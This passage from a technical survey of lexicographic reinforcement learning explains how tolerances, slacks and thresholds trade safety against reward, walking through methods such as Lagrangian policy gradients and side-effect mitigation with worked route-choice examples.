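- η is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions in the same state, on any objective.

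A designer usually cannot check the last condition in advance, because it depends on values the agent has yet to learn. Read literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, where the difference is zero. It presumably applies only to actions with different values, since lower-priority objectives matter only when actions tie.

Shrinking η during training removes the need to know this difference, but if η shrinks faster than the estimation errors, the agent may permanently reject one of two tied actions. Skalse and colleagues expect a very slow decrease to work in practice, although they do not prove it.

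They also prove that when the tolerance is too large, the agent eventually loses at most η/(1 − γ) on each of the first two objectives, compared with a policy that is optimal under the strict order. This is the same bound as for LVI. The loss on the third objective has no such limit, because a larger tolerance can let the agent choose an action that is better on the second objective but arbitrarily bad on the third.

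### Lagrange multipliers

The second method by Skalse and colleagues is a policy-gradient method. Once the agent has reached values k₁ to kᵢ₋₁ on the higher objectives, it maximizes Jᵢ subject to Jⱼ ≥ kⱼ − η for every j < i. It handles these constraints by maximizing a weighted sum:

Jᵢ + Σⱼ λⱼ(Jⱼ − kⱼ + η)

Each λⱼ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training so the designer doesn't have to choose it. While Jⱼ is below its limit, λⱼ grows and the agent puts more weight on objective j. While Jⱼ is above the limit, λⱼ shrinks, though never below zero.

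Optimizing the objectives one after another could be slow, so the agent trains on all of them at once with different learning rates. The rates for lower-priority objectives are smaller and fall faster, so that the higher-priority objectives have almost settled by the time the lower ones have much effect. The tolerance η also falls to zero. If it stayed fixed at δ, the constraints would resemble those of global slack, but the convergence theorem does not cover that case.

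The theorem transfers the guarantee of a single-objective algorithm to several objectives. Skalse and colleagues apply it to two established algorithms:

- **Advantage actor-critic (A2C):** the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve under the priority order. This requires finite states and actions, a value estimate that is linear in suitable features, and a policy under which the agent can get from any state to any other.
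- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO):** the method converges to a near-optimal policy overall. This requires two-layer networks with a particular form and starting weights, and the remaining error vanishes as the networks become infinitely wide.

### Experiments with safety as the first objective

Skalse and colleagues first measured how training time grows with the number of objectives, using random MDPs with 256 or 512 states, and found that the growth was sublinear.

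They then ranked low cost first and high reward second in three simulated tasks. They compared a neural network version of their Q-learning method and both policy-gradient versions with three algorithms for constrained problems, and ran each algorithm ten times per task.

| Task | Source of cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | leaving a safe region | Q-learning earned the most reward of the safer methods; the policy-gradient versions had lower costs but earned less |
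| Cross a grid with some random moves | entering unsafe squares | Q-learning was the safest but earned no reward; the policy-gradient versions earned the most |
| Drive through a busy intersection | collisions | every algorithm had about the same cost as a random agent, but rewards still rose |

On the grid, the agent moved in a random direction 10% of the time. Under strict priority, it should give up any amount of reward to lower risk even slightly, so a safe policy that never reaches the goal can be optimal. Permitting a small loss of safety might let the agent reach the goal, but neither method is designed to allow this.

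Skalse and colleagues describe the agents in the intersection experiment as failing gracefully, since they still improved the second objective when the first was too difficult. This could be a drawback in a safety application. The car learned to reach its destination more often without learning to avoid collisions, so a designer who looked only at the reward would see steady progress.

Tercan and Prabhu point out that neither method lets the designer treat all values above a threshold as equal. Their own algorithm allows this, but it lacks a comparable guarantee for realistic policies.

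### Tolerances for continuous actions

Deleting actions from a list is impossible when the actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot's joints. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a test that the agent can apply to any action. Let cᵢ(s, a) be 1 if the action's value on objective i is within ηᵢ of the best in that state, and 0 otherwise. With n objectives, the combined value is:

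Q(s, a) = Σᵢ ln cᵢ(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a), with i running from 1 to n − 1

Since ln 1 is 0, a permitted action keeps its value on the last objective. A forbidden action has a value of minus infinity, because ln 0 is minus infinity. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is zero for every forbidden action.

The agent first learns objective 1 alone. Its training also rewards randomness, so it discovers many nearly optimal actions. To learn the next objective, it draws actions from the policy for objective 1, discards those that fail the test, and favours the remaining ones with higher value on the new objective.

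Rietz and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that had to avoid an arch-shaped obstacle and, as a second priority, reach a goal. They first trained the agent on each objective separately. When they combined the two results without more training, the agent had no collisions but sometimes got stuck inside the arch, because its values for the second objective were still based on being able to drive through the obstacle. After further training on saved data, it learned to go around and performed about as well as a conventional path planner.

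They also compared the method with five alternatives on learning to reach the goal without losing the ability to avoid the obstacle. None of the alternatives kept collisions at zero, as the method did, and some reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle. One alternative used the same test but penalized forbidden actions instead of excluding them, and it also failed to maintain the priority. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm with nine-dimensional actions used the method and stayed out of a forbidden region. An arm trained on the sum of the two objectives passed through that region.

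A local tolerance suits collision avoidance because collisions greatly change an action's value, so a moderate ηᵢ separates safe actions from unsafe ones. For objectives such as time or energy, small losses can still add up over many steps, as they do in LVI. The published test also compares each action with the best of all actions rather than the best of those still permitted, so with three or more objectives there may be no action that passes every test.

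Rietz and colleagues prove convergence only for finite sets of actions. The continuous version relies on neural networks and sampling, and has no such proof.

### Algorithms from 2025 and 2026

LPA can stop too early because projecting a direction onto one cone after another may undo an earlier correction. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, address this with Dykstra's algorithm, which repeats the round of projections and keeps track of the corrections until it reaches the nearest direction that satisfies every constraint. If gᵢ is the gradient of objective i and d is the direction of the update, each constraint is:

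gᵢ · d ≥ −εᵢ

The tolerance εᵢ is zero by default. Qiu and colleagues report that Dykstra's algorithm was up to 20 times as fast as general-purpose solvers on problems with fewer than 100 objectives.

The agent also varies which objective it works on. Before each update, it picks an objective at random and tries to improve it while protecting those with higher priority. If no update direction does both, it tries the next objective up the list, and so on. With three objectives, at least a third of the updates therefore target the first. This prevents training from stalling when the gradients conflict, and the designer does not have to set thresholds in units of reward.

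Qiu and colleagues report that LPPG-RL performed better and more stably than LPA and the PPO method by Skalse and colleagues in a two-dimensional navigation task. The comparison is limited because LPPG-RL aims at the strict order by default, while LPA was designed for thresholds.

Their convergence theorem has a weakness similar to that of projection with Δ = 0. It limits the step size to 2gᵢ · d/(Lᵢ‖d‖²), which is zero whenever the projected direction d is orthogonal to a higher objective's gradient gᵢ. With εᵢ = 0, this happens whenever a constraint affects the update. Regularly returning to the higher objectives may repair the damage from larger steps, but the theorem does not show this.

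A positive εᵢ would limit the loss from each update relative to the current policy. Because that policy changes with every update, εᵢ would not set a total slack. If each update may lower the first objective by 0.001, 10,000 updates could lower it by 10.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an action-selection rule that keeps LVI's local tolerance but applies it to learned Q values. Like LVI, it applies the tolerance in each state separately, so it prevents neither the build-up of losses nor the branch-by-branch error.

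The paper also suggests replacing the fixed tolerance with a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest Q values in the state. The tolerance then scales with the rewards, but it also depends on the worst available action. For the driver's three routes, which take 25, 27 and 40 minutes, a tolerance of 10% is 1.5 minutes and permits only the motorway. If a 65-minute forest track opens, the tolerance rises to 4 minutes and the driver can also take the ring road, even though nobody would choose the track.

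## How to choose slacks and thresholds

A tolerance can absorb errors in estimated values, or it can limit how much of a higher-priority objective the agent may give up. These purposes call for different sizes, so a designer should first decide which one the tolerance is for.

### Allowing for errors and allowing for sacrifices

If every estimate is within ε of the true value, two equally good options can appear up to 2ε apart, so a tolerance of 2ε keeps both. It may also keep an option that is worse by up to 4ε, because errors can make the difference look up to 2ε smaller than it is. The designer should reduce this tolerance as the estimates improve, which Skalse and colleagues do during training.

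The values a planner computes also have errors, because the planner stops value iteration before it fully converges. If the last round of updates changed no value by more than c, the values are within γc/(1 − γ) of the correct ones. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.001, the error can be about 0.1, roughly a hundred times c.

How much a user will sacrifice, such as 3 minutes of travel time for a safer route, depends on the user's preferences, so better estimates are no reason to reduce it. Tercan and Prabhu observe that the slacks for which lexicographic value iteration (LVI) has guarantees are generally too small to express those preferences.

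When both purposes apply, the designer has to choose which mistake to avoid. Suppose a driver accepts a loss of 3 minutes and every estimated travel time is within half a minute of the truth. A tolerance of 4 minutes never rules out an acceptable route, but it may allow one 5 minutes slower than the fastest. A tolerance of 2 minutes keeps the real loss within 3 minutes, but it may rule out a route just over 1 minute slower. The smaller tolerance is better if the higher-priority objective is safety.

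### Absolute amounts, percentages and targets

A designer can state a slack as an amount or as a percentage of the best result. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a percentage slack, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip, with a threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes. The table adds an absolute slack of 5 minutes and shows the longest trip each rule allows.

| Fastest route | Slack of 5 minutes | Slack of 20% | Threshold of 30 minutes |
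|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| 25 minutes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 35 minutes | 40 | 42 | out of reach |
| 120 minutes | 125 | 144 | out of reach |

The three rules agree for a 25-minute trip, so a designer who tests only that trip cannot tell them apart. A percentage slack is useful when task sizes vary widely and the acceptable loss grows with the task. An absolute slack is better if a lost minute matters equally on every trip, and a threshold is better if there is a real deadline.

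A percentage slack makes sense only if the objective has a meaningful zero. Suppose a delivery company's best policy earns 100 and spends 99, for a profit of 1. A slack of 10% of profit is 0.1, while 10% of revenue is 10. If the best value is zero, as with a penalty the agent can avoid completely, every percentage gives a slack of zero and the strict order applies.

Adding a constant to the rewards also changes a percentage slack. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 100. This doesn't change the ranking of policies or affect an absolute slack, but if the best value was 1, a 10% slack grows from 0.1 to 10.1.

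Multiplying the optimal value by a fraction also fails when values are negative. If the fastest trip has a value of −25, multiplying by 0.8 to allow 20% slack gives a limit of −20, which no route can meet. The correct limit for a slack of ρ is V₁* − ρ|V₁*|, which is −30 when ρ = 0.2.

Success probabilities close to 1 need particular care because a small slack can multiply the failure rate. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.99, a slack of 0.01 allows a policy that succeeds with probability 0.98, which doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%. The same slack allows 11 times as many failures if the best success probability is 0.999, but only 2% more if it is 0.5.

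The effect of a percentage slack on a probability also depends on whether the designer measures success or failure. With a success rate of 0.99, a slack of 1% of the success rate lets the failure rate rise from 1% to 1.99%, while a slack of 1% of the failure rate lets it rise only to 1.01%. Stating the slack as a number of extra failures per 10,000 missions avoids this ambiguity and makes the added risk easier to judge.

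### Finding a useful range for a threshold

For a single task with two objectives, a threshold τ at or below V₁* permits the same policies as a slack of V₁* − τ. The threshold affects the trade-off only when it lies between the best achievable value of objective 1 and the value that results from optimizing objective 2 alone. For the driver with three routes, these values are 25 minutes on the motorway and 40 minutes on the back road.

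A threshold below 25 minutes restores the strict order, and with a threshold of 40 minutes or more, the agent chooses by risk alone. Between these limits, the agent may use all the time up to the threshold for any reduction in risk, however small.

A loose threshold can also waste time without lowering the risk. Suppose another road takes 29 minutes and has the same risk score of 1 as the 27-minute ring road. With a threshold of 30 minutes, the two roads tie on both objectives, so the agent may take either. Adding uncapped travel time as the last objective makes the agent choose the ring road.

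Ding notes that setting thresholds requires some idea of each objective's range of values. One of the two ways Ding describes to get this is to run a learner on weighted sums of the objectives first and use the results, a method Ding attributes to Issabekov and Vamplew (2012).

The other approach is to adjust the thresholds during operation. Hayes, Howley and Mannion proposed this in *Dynamic Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering* (2020), using evaluations of the system's previous performance to set each threshold. Tercan and Prabhu describe the method as a heuristic for tasks with several agents, where the number of thresholds grows quickly with the number of agents.

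Thresholds based on past performance can drift downward. Suppose a designer resets a threshold to 95% of the latest score after every evaluation. The agent gains nothing by exceeding the threshold, so it may settle there. If it does so each time, the threshold falls to about 60% of its starting value after ten resets. Basing the threshold on the best score so far prevents this decline, but a single lucky evaluation can then set a threshold that no policy meets on average.

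### The exchange rate implied by a slack

To choose a slack within the useful range, the designer needs to know how much each unit of slack improves objective 2. Let V₂*(δ₁) be the best value of objective 2 when the slack on objective 1 is δ₁. If the agent can randomize, this function is concave, so each extra unit of slack improves objective 2 by no more than the one before.

To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin before each trip to choose between the best policy for a slack of 1 minute and the best policy for a slack of 3 minutes. The average loss is at most 2 minutes, and the average value of objective 2 is halfway between the values of the two policies. So the best policy for a slack of 2 minutes must do at least as well on objective 2. The same argument works with a biased coin for every other slack between 1 and 3 minutes.

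The slope of this function is the exchange rate between the two objectives. In the linear program that Miura and colleagues, among others, use for global slack, δ₁ appears only in the limit on objective 1, so the function consists of straight segments. The solver can return the slope as the dual value, or shadow price, of that limit. The table shows the slope for the driver, who starts on the motorway with a risk score of 5.

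| Slack | Lowest expected risk | Risk removed per extra minute | Price of removing one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 2 | 0.5 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 0.92 | 0.077 | 13 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.38 | 0.077 | 13 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | no risk left to remove |

The first 2 minutes of slack let the driver move from the motorway to the ring road, which removes 4 points of risk. Any further slack goes towards the back road, which takes another 13 minutes to remove the last point. A driver who sets a slack of 3 minutes therefore accepts a rate of 13 minutes per point for the third minute, perhaps without realizing it.

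The trade-off rate between minutes and points can change abruptly. It is half a minute per point at 1.9 minutes and 13 minutes per point at 2.1 minutes. At exactly 2 minutes, the best policy is to take the ring road every time, which is consistent with any rate between those two.

If the agent cannot randomize, the function is a staircase. The driver's risk stays at 5 until the slack reaches 2 minutes, then falls to 1 and stays there until the slack reaches 15. The slope between the steps is zero, so the designer must divide the gain at each step by the extra loss needed to reach it. Concavity applies only to the objective directly below the one with slack, since objectives further down can lose value as the slack increases.

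### Calculating the slack needed to avoid side effects

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) uses slack to limit how much task performance an agent gives up to avoid side effects, such as dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. The agent learns the penalty for side effects from human feedback or its own exploration, then plans again.

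An extended abstract from the same year, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, gives an algorithm for calculating the slack:

1. Find the best value for the task with every action available.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect and find the best value again.
3. Set δ to the difference between the two values. If the agent can no longer complete the task, the algorithm returns an infinite slack.

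In one of their test problems, a car splashes water if it crosses a puddle at high speed. Each move has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Suppose the lowest-cost route takes 20 moves at high speed and crosses three puddles. If slowing down for the puddles adds less cost than driving around them, the best splash-free trip has a cost of 23, so the slack is 3 (ignoring discounting).

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), a longer journal article, proves that this is the smallest slack with which the agent can avoid all side effects. The proof applies to a slack on the whole policy. Under the (1 − γ)δ rule, with the experiments' γ of 0.95, a total slack of 3 becomes 0.15 per action. LVI would therefore rule out slowing down at a puddle, which has a cost of 1.

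Avoiding all harm can also take a lot of extra slack for little benefit. The second objective's best value is a concave function of the slack, so the last units of slack improve it the least. If the driver with three routes treated risk as a side effect, the algorithm would return a slack of 15 minutes, although the first 2 minutes remove four of the five points of risk.

Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an example in which a slack of half the optimal value avoids all side effects, while a slack of a quarter leaves an expected penalty of 3. If given the larger slack, the agent uses all of it, even when the user would not consider the improvement worthwhile. They also warn that a very large slack can allow the agent to leave its task undone.

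The extended abstract reports success on three types of problem. The journal article gives detailed results for two, pushing a box and driving past puddles, each on five 15 × 15 grids. Mild side effects carried a penalty of 5 and severe ones 10. A splash was severe if pedestrians were nearby.

The type of feedback made a large difference. The agent needed the fewest samples when a person watched it and replaced its unacceptable actions. With 500 samples, the agent also reduced side effects substantially by asking for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions, or for a person's approval of them. It learned nothing about mild harm from a person who objected only to severe harm. Demonstrations did not always help, partly because the demonstrated actions sometimes broke the slack limit.

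Saisubramanian and colleagues then varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated amount. As the slack increased, the average penalty tended to fall, while the cost of the task changed only slightly. The full slack was therefore a reasonable choice in these problems, but it might not be in a task where the only harmless route is very long.

In some box-pushing problems, every route to the goal caused harm, so the algorithm returned no finite slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% of the expected task cost instead, because the calculated slacks in the other problems were typically within 15%. A percentage works here because every move has a positive cost, so the best total is not close to zero. However, the task cost of avoiding harm in one problem is weak evidence of how much extra task cost a user would accept to reduce harm in another. In general, they leave the choice of slack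 to the user.

If the necessary slack is more than the user will accept, it may be easier to change the environment, for instance by removing the rug. In the journal article's version, a person picks the change whose reduction in penalty, minus its cost, is largest. The agent's slack is still measured from its best result in the original environment, so a series of changes cannot move the reference point.

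*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to harm that arises from the combined actions of several agents. Its lexicographic Q-learning method keeps each assigned task within a given slack of its optimum, so someone still has to choose the slack.

### Whether a slack is easier to set than a weight

The main alternative is to subtract side effects from the task reward with an explicit weight. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses rewards of the form:

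R(s) = R_spec(s) − λd(s, b)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified, and d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline b, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The designer has to choose λ instead of a slack.

Miura and colleagues argue that weights that balance the objectives well are hard to find, and that bad ones can lead to unexpected behaviour. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the task and the side effects may have different units, such as minutes and the cost of cleaning a rug, and that a weighted sum may not guarantee good performance on the task. Tercan and Prabhu accept that weights can be preferable when all the objectives have comparable units, such as money, but consider such cases uncommon.

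A slack also makes the result less dependent on the scale of the penalty. With two objectives, multiplying every side-effect penalty by ten does not change which policies are best within the slack. If the penalty instead had a fixed weight, the same change would make the agent willing to give up ten times as much of its task to avoid the same harm. This matters when the agent learns the penalty from limited feedback.

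Experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues fit this argument, although they are not a clean test of it. The researchers adapted a weighted method to their setting, tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. The method performed poorly with learned penalties, regardless of the amount of feedback. It did much better when given the true penalties, and was sometimes comparable to an agent that knew in advance which actions to avoid. Errors in the learned penalties were therefore a large part of the problem.

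The case against slack is that it still requires an exchange rate, but leaves it implicit and lets it vary from task to task. Suppose the driver regularly makes a second trip, choosing between a 25-minute road with a risk score of 5 and a 31-minute road with a score of 0. With a slack of 3 minutes, the best policy takes each road half the time and has an expected risk of 2.5. Removing another point would add only 1.2 minutes, but that would exceed the slack. On the first trip, the same slack lets the driver reduce risk at a rate of 13 minutes per point.

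Moving one minute of slack from the first trip to the second would lower the total risk from about 3.4 to 2.7, with the same total loss of time. A designer who had given risk the same weight relative to time on both trips would have noticed this. The objection is weaker if the losses fall on different people or each trip has its own deadline, because a minute saved on one trip then cannot make up for an extra minute on the other.

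When an agent has to follow norms, a strict order makes it minimize violations first, and the designer has to specify only what counts as a violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes the version with thresholds as more controversial because the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary". A designer can make the choice less arbitrary by calculating how much more reward the agent would gain from each additional violation.

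The choice between setting a slack and setting an exchange rate depends on which the designer knows better. A patient might not know how many minutes of treatment a side effect is worth but be certain that the treatment must not take more than an extra hour. A company that pays for both fuel and repairs already knows the exchange rate, so a slack on either cost would only distort its choice.

A designer can also combine a slack with a weight. The agent then maximizes V₂ + wV₁ subject to V₁ ≥ V₁* − δ₁, where w is the minimum gain in objective 2 that justifies losing one unit of objective 1. If the driver requires each extra minute to remove at least 0.2 points of risk, the agent takes the ring road every time and uses only 2 minutes of the 3-minute slack. The slack still limits the loss on objective 1 if the weight or the risk scores are wrong.

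A designer can also infer a person's preferences from evidence instead of asking for a number. Lu (2025), a doctoral thesis on multi-objective reinforcement learning, notes that preferences are often unknown or hard to elicit explicitly, and develops an algorithm that infers weights. The designer can convert these weights into a slack by solving the weighted problem and measuring the loss on the first objective. For example, if a person values a point of risk at 2 minutes, the best route is the ring road, which corresponds to a slack of 2 minutes.

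### A procedure for choosing a global slack

These considerations suggest the following steps for a task with two objectives:

1. **Choose the unit.** State the loss in the objective's own units, such as minutes per trip or extra failures per 10,000 missions.
2. **Find the range.** Optimize each objective alone, using the other only to break ties. The difference between the two values of objective 1 is the largest slack worth considering.
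3. **Solve for several slacks in that range.** Record the value of both objectives and the slope each time.
4. **Judge the price.** Look for points where the slope drops sharply, and ask whether the user would pay the exchange rate beyond them.
5. **Evaluate the policy.** Calculate its actual loss and compare it with the slack.

The driver's largest useful slack is 40 − 25 = 15 minutes. Solving with slacks of 1, 2, 3 and 10 minutes shows that the extra time needed to remove each point of risk jumps at 2 minutes. A slack of 2 minutes is the best choice unless the driver would spend 13 minutes to remove one point of risk.

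In step 5, a planner with an accurate model can calculate the expected loss exactly. Otherwise, the designer has to run the policy and measure the loss, which can take many episodes when the slack is small. For example, if the true success rate is 0.98, the designer needs about 1,800 episodes for the difference from 0.99 to equal three standard errors.

Global slack allows large losses in rare episodes, which the average may not reveal, so the designer should also check the worst episodes and each starting state that matters. If the environment changes, the designer should repeat step 3, because the same slack may then lead to a very different trade-off between the objectives.

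With more objectives, the designer can work down the priority list, but has to recheck the lower levels after changing a slack higher up.

### Searching for a local slack

Some planners and learning algorithms offer only a local slack η, and the total loss it causes is hard to predict. The value η = (1 − γ)δ is a safe starting point but often leaves most of δ unused. It is better to try several values of η, calculate the total loss of each resulting policy, and keep the policy with the best second objective among those that lose no more than δ.

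In LVI with two objectives and a single priority order, an action becomes available when η reaches its shortfall, V₁(s) − Q₁(s, a). These shortfalls do not depend on η, so the planner can calculate them once, sort them and test only those values. This is why the driver with detours of 2, 2 and 3 minutes had only three possible results. In a large task with thousands of different shortfalls, the planner can test a sample spread across the sorted list.

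The search should not stop at the first value that loses too much, because a larger η can lead to a smaller loss. Suppose a road has ten small detours, each of which adds half a minute and removes 0.1 points of risk. At the start, the driver can instead choose a different road that adds 1 minute and removes 2 points. With η = 0.5, only the small detours are available, so the driver takes all ten and loses 5 minutes. With η = 1, the driver can also choose the other road, and does so because it removes more risk, which reduces the loss to 1 minute.

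With three objectives, the shortfalls on the second objective depend on which actions remain after applying the first slack, η₁, so the planner has to recalculate them for every value of η₁. Testing 20 slack values for each of the first two objectives means evaluating up to 400 policies.

Learned values also complicate the choice of slack. Li and Czarnecki adjusted their driving agent's safety slack by hand after training. The agent had learned its lower-priority values under the old slack, so they may no longer match the actions that the new slack permits. The designer therefore has to run the adjusted policy to see how it performs. If the designer tests many slacks, some policies will meet the limit by luck, so the chosen one needs a final test on new episodes.
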